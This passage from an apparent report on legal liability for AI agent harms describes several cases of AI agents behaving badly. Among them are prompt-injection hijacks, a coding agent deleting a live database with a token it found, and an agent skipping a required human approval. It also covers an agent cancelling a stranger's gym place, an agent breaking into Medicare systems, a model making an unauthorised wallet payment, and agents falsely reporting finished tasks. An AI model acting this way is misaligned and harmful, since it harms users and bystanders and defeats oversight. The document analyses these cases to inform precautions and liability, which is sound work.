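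Police and government agencies describe a similar trend in much less detail. INTERPOL (2026) linked AI to more than half of cybercrime in Africa, and allAfrica's *Over Half of Africa's Cybercrimes Are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts it at 55% of reported cases. A crime can involve AI because a chatbot improved the grammar of a scam email, so this figure is of little use for estimating how often an agent carried out the attack. In November, the European Union's cybersecurity agency warned that AI was industrialising cyberattacks and shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).

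People who sell payment and fraud-prevention services also think banks are behind. Axios' *AI's threat to your money* quotes Laura Spiekerman, cofounder of the fraud-prevention firm Alloy, who wants customers to keep savings separate from everyday money, with better protection. Juan Pablo Ortega, cofounder of the payments company Yuno, suggested a second check on large payments. Both have a commercial interest in the subject, but these measures would help whether the thief was a person, a criminal's agent or the customer's own hijacked agent.

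### Criminals who hijack somebody else's agent

In a prompt injection attack, a criminal without a password plants an instruction in an email, web page or document and waits for an agent to read it. Developers train models to follow the user and ignore such instructions, but this training sometimes fails.

The user may not notice that an agent has been hijacked. In one test scenario, a person asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and one of the messages is a fake advertisement containing a planted instruction. The agent follows the instruction, marks a message about a contract deadline as read, and leaves that message out of its summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline. A hijacked agent with permission to send money or forward files could do more direct damage.

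Criminals have used the technique against companies too. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then gave the group the logins it held, including keys to several AI providers' services. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days with similar methods.

Criminals can achieve the same result with malicious software that looks useful. Some set up websites that offered cheap access to well-known AI models and persuaded visitors to install apps imitating products such as Claude Code. The apps copied the logins on victims' devices and, if a victim replaced a login, sent the criminals the new one. A malicious add-on for a genuine agent could be just as dangerous, because the user may give the add-on access to the same accounts.

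A criminal with a stolen login or access token doesn't need to fool the model. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for logins that programmers had left in the code. Stolen keys to AI services are valuable because the owner pays for the thief's computing and the thief's activity appears under the owner's name. A developer that traces an attack to a customer's account may therefore have found another victim rather than the attacker. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys.

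### How often prompt injection works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan with several AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models, most of them from late 2025, and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final answer to the user.

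Participants could read the agent's conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to these attacks, rather than an estimate of how often such crimes succeed.

Newer models do better, but they vary widely. In July 2026, Anthropic published results from a follow-up test that Gray Swan built with the same kinds of partners. The test used 28 new scenarios, with risks such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment, and 1,130 attacks selected because they tended to work on more than one model. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Among the other non-Claude models that Anthropic named, the chance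 within 15 attempts ranged from 16.5% for Muse Spark to 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Anthropic published this comparison of its own product with its rivals', so it calls for some caution. However, Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the rivals' public versions may have had some. Results also depend on which models the attacker practised against. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a November Gray Swan test that replays 85 recorded agent tasks, advises caution in comparing models because the automated attacker trained against Claude.

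The setting matters as much as the model. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers who had refined their methods through practice, with these results when the model used extended reasoning:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
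| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Attacks succeeded at almost the same rate in the coding and computer-use tests, but these averages don't show how the successes were distributed. In coding, about 45 successful attacks were spread over 13 scenarios. In computer use, all 15 or so came from a single scenario, so an attacker who found that weakness could have used it repeatedly. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* notes that other developers don't publish separate rates for each setting, which makes it hard for an integrator to compare models for a particular job.

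In the browser test, one safeguard checked incoming material for planted instructions and another blocked dangerous actions, so an attack had to get past both. None of the 1,290 attempts did. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls this a big deal, but notes that OpenAI admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The result is impressive, but if one attempt in 500 could get through, a test of this size would still have about an 8% chance of recording no successes. A review of a later Anthropic release, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports better resistance to prompt injection.

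A low success rate still matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.2% per attempt, the chance is about 3% after 15 attempts and 86% after 1,000.

Repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if each attempt were independent, because some scenarios resist almost every attack and others are easy. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier test in which a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time. The chance of success rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, it would have risen to 38% and 99%.

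Repeated attempts against one person also make detection more likely. But a criminal can instead plant one instruction on a popular web page and reach every agent that reads it. If a million agents read it and 0.2% obeyed, the criminal would control 2,000 of them. The true number could be close to zero or far higher, because the same text often has the same effect on every copy of a model. A rate of 0.2% is too high for an integrator with millions of users to ignore. A spending cap in the payment tool's code would still limit each loss.

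### Should a company answer for a stranger's crime?

The criminal is responsible, but may be anonymous, abroad or out of money. A bank may refund some victims, and other victims will look for a company to sue.

A company's usual defence is that someone else's crime came between its conduct and the loss. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that, under English law, a person is usually liable for a loss only if it would not have happened without what they did or failed to do, and no intervening act broke the chain of causation. A stranger's deliberate crime is a typical intervening act because the stranger freely chose to cause the harm.

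Defendants can't escape liability by blaming a criminal if preventing that crime was part of their job. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), the English Court of Appeal held a decorator liable for a theft because he had gone out and left his client's house unlocked. The purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out, so the theft did not excuse him. American law is similar. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a third party's crime does not protect a defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent.

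In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applied these ideas to AI. The Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, promotes the use of English law for new technology. In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, Lavy, Munden and colleagues set out the Taskforce's view of how existing law treats companies that did not mean to cause harm. The Taskforce thinks a company that develops or deploys AI is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of it. According to Slaughter and May, the Taskforce makes exceptions where the AI was obviously dangerous and where the company should have prevented the misuse.

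Some summaries make the conclusion sound firmer. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that misuse by independent bad actors breaks the chain of causation, without mentioning exceptions. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker mentions the exception for obviously dangerous AI but not the one for misuse that the company should have prevented. He sat on the expert group that advised the drafters, so his account carries some weight, but the exception he omits is the most likely to matter for agents with access to money. An ordinary payment agent isn't obviously dangerous, but its integrator may well have had a duty to stop strangers from controlling it.

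The statement is an influential but non-binding opinion, and few AI liability cases have reached the courts. The Taskforce's position changed little after a public consultation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

The Taskforce's scheme is difficult to apply to hijacked agents. The Taskforce expects companies to be liable for harm that AI causes by acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the Taskforce considers a developer more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. When an agent follows a planted instruction and pays a thief, a stranger has misused it, but it has also acted without its user's approval. The company will emphasise the misuse, while the victim will point to how much the company let the agent do on its own.

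The main argument for holding companies liable is that a company releasing an agent can now expect criminals to misuse it. In August 2025, Anthropic said it expected AI-run extortion to become more common. In November it predicted that the espionage group's techniques would spread, and by September 2026 it reported that they had reached every class of attacker it had investigated. Developers also publish how often prompt injection succeeds against their models.

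I would not expect foreseeability to be enough by itself, however.

Phones, email and cars have foreseeable criminal uses, but their makers aren't liable for every crime that involves them. A victim would also need to point to a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken and that would have prevented the loss. This is hard when the criminal is the developer's customer and each request looks like honest security work, because refusing all such requests would also hurt the people who defend computer systems. The victim's case is much stronger if the developer had spotted the criminal and left the account open.

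When criminals hijack a payment agent, the missing precaution is usually easier to identify, such as a human check on new bank details in the furniture maker's case. The integrator is therefore more likely to be held responsible than a developer whose customer lied about being a security tester.

Using a developer's published warnings about misuse as evidence against it could discourage companies from publishing them. Courts can reduce this problem by asking what a reasonable developer would have known. Anthropic's reports are public, so its competitors can learn about misuse from them, even if they publish nothing themselves.

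### How open-weight models change the answer

Anthropic could ban the accounts in these cases, but a developer that has published a model's weights has no such control over the copies. A victim's claim against that developer would therefore have to focus on the decision to publish. The victim might argue that the model was obviously dangerous, or that the developer should have tested it more thoroughly. The developer could reply that the criminal had retrained the model to remove its safeguards, which makes the criminal's intervening act more substantial.

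But the developer also chose to give up control, knowing that it could not recall the model later, which is a good reason to require more care before release. Causation may be a bigger obstacle to the victim's claim. If the criminal could have used an equally capable open-weight model from another developer, the loss might have happened anyway. English courts can sometimes ask instead whether a defendant materially contributed to the damage, as Whittaker notes, but it is uncertain whether they would here.

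Criminals who want to hijack agents can also practise prompt injection on a private copy of an open-weight model as often as they like, and no developer will see the failed attempts. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so this practice could help against other companies' agents. It wouldn't always help, since they also published 95 attacks that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen but failed against every closed model. An integrator that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has to provide the monitoring that a developer might otherwise supply, which makes it harder to blame the developer when a planted instruction gets through.

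## When is a company negligent in giving an AI system access?

A company is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care, takes less care than a reasonable company would, and so causes a loss that the law compensates. Connecting an agent to a bank account or a database isn't negligent in itself, any more than giving an employee a company card is. Whether it is negligent depends on which precautions came with the access, what other precautions would have cost, and who could have taken them.

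### Duty, breach, causation and damage

A negligence claim has four elements, and the claimant has to prove all of them.

The first is a duty of care, which a company usually owes to its own customers, though the contract may limit it. A duty to strangers is harder to establish. Singapore's courts consider whether harm was foreseeable, whether the two parties were closely enough connected, and whether any policy reason counts against a duty. IMDA's working group applied this test to a hypothetical personal assistant that breaks into a cloud provider's servers to fetch its user's card details, exposing other customers' files. The group generally agreed that harm to the provider and those customers was foreseeable. But a duty to them would come close to a duty to everybody, so a court might refuse to impose one. A possible reply is that companies selling software on a large scale already have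 to fix security flaws that could harm people they have never met.

Breach means falling below the standard of reasonable care, even if the company never thought about the danger.

Negligence requires that the breach caused the loss. If a manager would have approved the wrong payment anyway, the lack of an approval step did not cause the loss. Causation can be very hard to prove when several companies built the system.

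The last element is recoverable damage. The claimant must prove how much was lost, and the loss must be of a foreseeable type. A major obstacle for claims involving payment agents is that English law and the law of many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage to property. The main exceptions cover defendants who took on responsibility for the claimant's affairs, as a financial adviser does. Singapore, by contrast, applies the same test of duty to financial loss as to other kinds. Whether a stranger who loses money through a careless company's agent has a good claim may therefore depend on the country.

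### Weighing a precaution against its cost

American lawyers often analyse breach of duty with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner who omits a precaution is careless if the burden of the precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*).

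Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the more useful version is marginal. If a precaution reduces the yearly probability from *P*₀ to *P*₁, a company should take it when

*B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*.

Suppose a company's payment agent has a 2% chance each year of causing one large loss. Having an employee approve payments would cost $20,000 a year and cut that chance to 0.5%.

| | If the loss would be $3 million | If the loss would be $300,000 |
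|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss without approval | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| Expected yearly loss with approval | $15,000 | $1,500 |
| Saving from approval | $45,000 | $4,500 |
| Cost of approval | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Is the company careless to omit it? | Yes | No |

The break-even point is a loss of about $1.33 million.

The marginal version also prevents the common error of comparing a precaution's cost with the full expected loss. An approval step costing $50,000 would pass that comparison if the expected loss were $60,000, but if it reduced the loss by only $45,000, it would cost $5,000 more than it saved.

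One precaution can also change the value of another. If the company writes a cap into the payment tool that limits the possible loss to $300,000, it moves from the first column to the second, and the approval step is no longer worth its cost. A programmer may need only an afternoon to write such a cap, so a company that had neither precaution would find it hard to defend itself by proving that human approval was expensive.

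The formula treats $300,000 taken from one large company the same as $3,000 taken from each of 100 pensioners. It has no obvious way to put a dollar value on the exposure of someone's medical records or a false accusation of fraud. It compares precautions for running an agent, but is little help in deciding whether the company should have used one at all.

Estimating the probabilities is a more practical problem, because nobody has decades of accident records for payment agents. If the true yearly chance of a $300,000 loss were 10% and approval still removed three quarters of it, the expected saving would be $22,500 a year, and the company would have to add the approval step after all. Companies also have a reason to pick numbers that favor them. The loss in the formula includes other people's losses, which a company may well leave out when it budgets.

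Judges and juries rarely do this arithmetic, and English courts weigh similar considerations without a formula. The arithmetic is still useful to a company deciding whether to take a precaution, because someone has to write down what the precaution would cost and what it would prevent.

### What each party should do

Two guides describe the precautions in detail. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, also addresses the companies that build them.

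Both start with minimal permissions. The Australian guidance includes a scenario in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage.

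IMDA advises companies to prefer limits that software enforces over limits written into the agent's instructions. One of its case studies is Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the limits and blocks anything outside them. The agent never receives the employees' salaries or bank details, so a planted instruction can't make it reveal them.

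The table combines the two sets of guidance with lessons from the cases below. In the Australian guidance, "developer" means whoever builds the agent, so the table lists most of its advice to developers under the integrator.

| Party | Reasonable precautions |
|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model to follow limits; test how often it ignores them; disclose known faults and the weaknesses of its safeguards |
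| Integrator | Enforce spending limits and permissions in code; request only the access the task needs; test the whole system; build in approval points and a way to stop the agent; pass on known faults |
| Operator | Start with low-risk tasks; give each agent its own identity and minimal permissions; keep live passwords and tokens out of test systems; keep backups the agent can't reach; name the people who approve and monitor its actions |
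| User | Set clear limits; connect only the accounts the task needs; read approval requests before accepting them |
| Account provider | Offer narrow tokens; check permission at each request; make destructive actions slow or reversible |

The user's row is short because IMDA's legal group suggested judging consumers by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and doubted that such a person should have to watch a general-purpose agent all the time. Constant supervision may save the user little or no effort compared with doing the task themselves.

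Disclosure helps only if it is specific. If the integrator in the earlier example had disclosed that its agent sometimes misread account numbers, the furniture maker could have added a check to compare each number with the supplier's record. It would not have known to add that check from a warning that "agents may act unexpectedly". General disclaimers can still narrow a company's duty, although Singapore and some other countries limit what a company may disclaim. IMDA's group worried that if everyone along the chain disclaims responsibility, the user ends up with all of it.

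A claimant could use both documents as evidence of what careful companies do, though neither is binding law. The Australian guidance would be a strict standard because it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out many of the payment products now on sale. A court probably wouldn't call the whole industry careless on that basis.

However, common practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Learned Hand, again the judge, held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available safeguard. A company that connects an agent to a bank account against official advice should at least be able to explain which precautions made that reasonable.

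### The coding agent that deleted a live database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job for PocketOS in a staging environment, a test copy where mistakes shouldn't affect customers. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts that the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting some stored data, which belonged to the live system.

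The agent had found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The command took nine seconds. Railway's ordinary backups were in the same storage volume as the database, so they appeared to be gone too.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the damage the next day: people were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway turned out to have separate off-site backups. It restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane on the Sunday, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.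 The lasting loss was therefore much smaller than the first reports suggested, though the rental companies lost a weekend's normal business.

At least three companies could have prevented or limited the harm.

A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly, as the agent did, had no such delay (Railway engineer Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Railway extended the delay to direct commands within days of the accident. US federal courts don't allow a later repair as proof of negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. But the delay on the website existed before the accident, so it is good evidence that Railway knew the danger and could deal with it cheaply.

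Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have limited the token's access. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token to one kind of task. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access available, but he conceded that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

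PocketOS kept this token where the agent could find it. Its test system had separate data but not separate credentials, so the separation failed as soon as the agent opened the file containing the token. Crane fairly responds that nobody at PocketOS knew how powerful the token was. His defense on backups is weaker, because Railway's documentation, which he quotes, warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and PocketOS had no recent copy anywhere else.

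Cursor, as the integrator, relied on written rules telling the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Crane points out that Cursor had also advertised guardrails that could stop such commands. If those guardrails were supposed to apply here, they failed. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented yet. Many news reports quoted the agent's apology, which listed the rules it had broken. The apology is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can generate a plausible confession whether or not it gives the real cause.

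Crane said he had contacted lawyers, but no court has decided who was negligent. Railway's missing delay looks hardest to defend, because the company had already built the delay and only needed to apply it to a second route. PocketOS's lack of an independent backup would probably reduce any damages it could recover. A claim against Anthropic would be harder, since a developer doesn't control where a customer leaves a token.

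### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Software moved money without human approval long before language models existed. Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, explained the causes in an October 2013 order.

Knight was updating the program that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, but did not test whether Power Peg still worked afterward.

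A technician installed the new code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. When the market opened, the eighth server read the switch the old way and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer recorded that earlier ones had been filled. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Its staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which started Power Peg on those too.

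The cheapest missing precaution was a second person to check the installation, which no written procedure at Knight required. A check costing $500 in staff time would have been worthwhile even if it reduced the chance of a $460 million loss by only one in 900,000. This calculation benefits from hindsight, since nobody at Knight expected a loss of that size. But a trading firm that handles billions of dollars a day should expect that faulty software could be very expensive.

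A working limit would have helped even after the bad installation. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. A spending limit written only in an agent's prompt is much the same, because the instruction can't itself block a payment.

Responsibility is unusually clear because Knight built, installed and ran the software, making it both integrator and operator in this report's terms. Knight itself bore the main loss, so outsiders had little to recover through a negligence claim. It needed about $400 million from investors to survive, and paid a $12 million penalty for breaking an SEC rule that requires brokers to have controls on their access to the market. Regulators can penalize a company for missing precautions in this way without waiting for a victim to sue.

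### Michigan's false accusations of fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) harmed many people outside the agency that used it. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used it to process unemployment claims and identify fraudulent claimants. It operated without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology. During that time, its finding of fraud could become the agency's decision.

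The state charged people accused of wrongly receiving money a penalty of 400% of the disputed amount and could take money from their wages and tax refunds, according to a document published by the Maryland General Assembly. Someone accused over $5,000 could face a $20,000 penalty on top of repayment. When people challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce supporting evidence, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

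Published error rates differ because they cover different groups of cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases and that the state found it wrong in 93% of those reviewed so far. The Associated Press (2017) clarified that the 93% applied to about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone. A later, wider review found that 85% of 40,195 computer-only cases were wrong, or roughly 34,000. The 85% figure is the better one for the whole period, though it excludes people who had already appealed, whom the Michigan Talent Investment Agency counted separately.

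The state was responsible for the main missing precaution, which was to have a person check the evidence before the agency accused anyone. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that Michigan later acknowledged it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions. Testing the system on a few hundred old cases with known answers would also have cost little compared with its $52 million price, and an error rate this high would have been hard to miss.

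The agency had little financial reason to look for errors, because it collected the penalties while the people it accused bore the losses from its errors. An organisation that doesn't count other people's losses can mistake even a very bad system for a success.

In their main case against the state, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the claimants argued that Michigan had taken their property without the fair process that its constitution guarantees. They didn't rely on an ordinary negligence claim because US states have broad immunity from those. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could receive money for this, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, Michigan Public (2022) reported. The Court of Claims gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*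 (2024). That was more than eight years after the agency had stopped the automatic decisions. The state had also repaid benefits and other money it had taken, though many people spent this on the lawyers they had needed.

The agency had hired three private companies to develop the system, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. Claimants also sued contractors in federal court, mainly over the denial of a fair process, and the case appears to have ended without a judgment against any of them. A contractor can argue that the agency, as operator, chose to treat the computer's findings as final. This defence is reasonable if the contractor delivered what the agency ordered and was open about the system's limits, but much weaker if the contractor knew the findings were unreliable and kept quiet.

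### Where human approval fails

Adding a person to the process would not have been enough in Michigan. The agency also reviewed about 28,000 fraud findings in which its staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had completed 14,454 of these reviews and reversed 6,872 findings, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). This reversal rate is lower than the one for findings made by the computer alone, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference doesn't show how much the staff helped.

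In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job. Averaging makes it look as if this person earned $500 every week, including the weeks of unemployment. A reviewer who sees only the average will probably agree that the claim was dishonest. Reviewers need the original evidence, such as the dates worked, and enough time and authority to disagree.

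People can also miss correct warnings. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's loss, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them.

The usual worry about AI agents is that people approve too much. IMDA warns of alert fatigue, when a person gets too many requests to give any of them proper attention, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it has usually been right. Deloitte, which advises banks, expects similar rubber-stamping where employees handle large volumes of agents' work. These warnings are plausible, but they don't measure how often approvals of agents fail.

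A company can measure whether its reviewers are checking an agent's actions. IMDA recommends recording how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take to decide. If an employee approves 400 payments in a row at three seconds each, the approval step provides very little protection. A low rejection rate alone is weaker evidence, because the agent may make few mistakes. Adding a few deliberately wrong payments to the queue would help show whether the agent is accurate or the reviewers are missing errors.

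Poor reviewing also changes the result of the Hand formula. The $20,000 approval step was worth its cost against a possible $3 million loss because it removed three quarters of the risk. If tired reviewers removed only one quarter, the yearly chance of that loss would fall from 2% to 1.5%, saving $15,000, which is less than the step costs. The company would still have to take care, but it should have spent the money on something better, such as a cap or a review of only the riskiest payments.

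Dayos, a software company in another of IMDA's case studies, focuses its engineers' attention on the internal computer-support requests where a mistake would be serious or difficult to undo. Its AI agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and someone audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

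Even an attentive reviewer can't stop an agent that can act without approval. IMDA's legal group heard of a real agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to authorise the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a workaround, which its permissions allowed, and released the change without him. The Australian guidance recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary. IMDA adds that if no supervisor is available, the system should refuse the action by default. For a payment agent, the bank connection should therefore reject any payment without valid approval, even if the invoice is due that night.

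## How does harm arise that nobody intended?

An AI agent can cause harm that nobody intended when a rule blocks its task and it has enough access to get round the rule. In one case, an agent released a software change without the approval of the head of engineering, who was off work. No criminal was directing the agent, and nobody had told it to skip his approval. Several of the best-documented cases of unintended harm follow the same pattern. Training can make such behaviour more likely if it rewards a model for results and overlooks how the model got them. Agents that exchange messages can also lead one another to behave this way.

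### A refusal treated as one more obstacle

When a step fails, the model generates its next step from text that now includes the error message and still includes the user's goal, so it may well generate another way to reach that goal. A sensible employee would look elsewhere for a missing page but stop if denied access. The model receives "page not found" and "access denied" in the same form, and how reliably it distinguishes between them depends on its training.

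An Australian whom the press calls Andrew asked OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, to book his morning gym classes. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent bypassed the gym's limit on advance bookings and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent cancelled the place of the first person on the list, which it could do because the booking software did not check whose place a customer was cancelling. This moved Andrew from fourth to third. He asked the agent to restore that person's place, but it could not.

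Customers move up a waiting list when somebody ahead of them leaves it. The agent had no permitted way to do what Andrew wanted, except to ask the gym for a favour.

The evidence for this story is thinner than the headlines suggest, consisting mainly of Andrew's own account to ABC News and his messages with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, which made many readers suspicious. He reportedly used one of Anthropic's Claude models but did not specify which. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, published a notice the next day, but ASD (2026) relied on ABC's report and described no investigation of its own. Accounts also differ on what the stranger lost. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent kicked the stranger off a waiting list, while Axios' *Making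 companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that it bumped the person from the class. The waiting-list version is better supported because the agent's messages refer to the list.

The evidence for the Medicare case is stronger, since OpenAI admitted that its agent had got in, and Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance scheme, confirmed the security flaw. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the public models' usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body, then broke into a statistics service run by Services Australia.

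Nobody has shown that the agent that broke into Medicare saw any medical histories. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or logins. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Neither statement rules out later discoveries, and OpenAI was reviewing its own agent. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in.

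Much less is established about an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba. IMDA says only that it started diverting graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, and doesn't give a cause. Mining earns digital money by running calculations, which adds to somebody's electricity bill and keeps the processors from doing other work. The case resembles the gym booking if the agent needed money to finish a task, but there must be a different explanation if mining had nothing to do with its task.

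A better-documented case involves a direct payment. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports on a page where OpenAI had listed 19 incidents by mid-October. In a test on 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and made an unauthorised payment from it to complete a task. The model's written reasoning included the question of permission, followed by the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because the information needed to use the wallet was public. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

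The wallet case suggests that giving the model better instructions may not prevent such harm. The model's text already contained the relevant objection, but the model generated a justification for going ahead anyway. It might have done the same with an instruction not to spend other people's money. A wallet that blocked the payment would have prevented the harm whatever justification the model generated.

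### What ordinary agents did in a laboratory

OpenAI's incidents mostly involve experimental models in tests. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents closer to the ones people install at home. They ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, stored files and a shared chat service, and they could run any command on their own machines. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks and were encouraged to try to break them.

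The study describes eleven failures. One agent was supposed to keep a piece of information confidential but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program. It did not reliably check that the information was gone, so the owner lost the use of the program and the information may still have been accessible. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not.

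Researchers who try to break something usually succeed eventually, so eleven failures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples and did not estimate rates. They also describe five cases beyond the eleven, including one in which an agent refused to help fake an email's sender and another in which an agent resisted manipulation. Many of the failures are closer to criminal misuse than to accident, because a person deliberately misled the agent.

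The agents were also much less persistent than the gym story suggests. They rarely used the features that let them continue working unprompted, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act on their own. Software faults may have caused some of this. Still, evidently not all agents tend to push past every obstacle. That tendency depends on the model, how much computing it may use on a task, and what its training rewarded.

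### Training that rewards results

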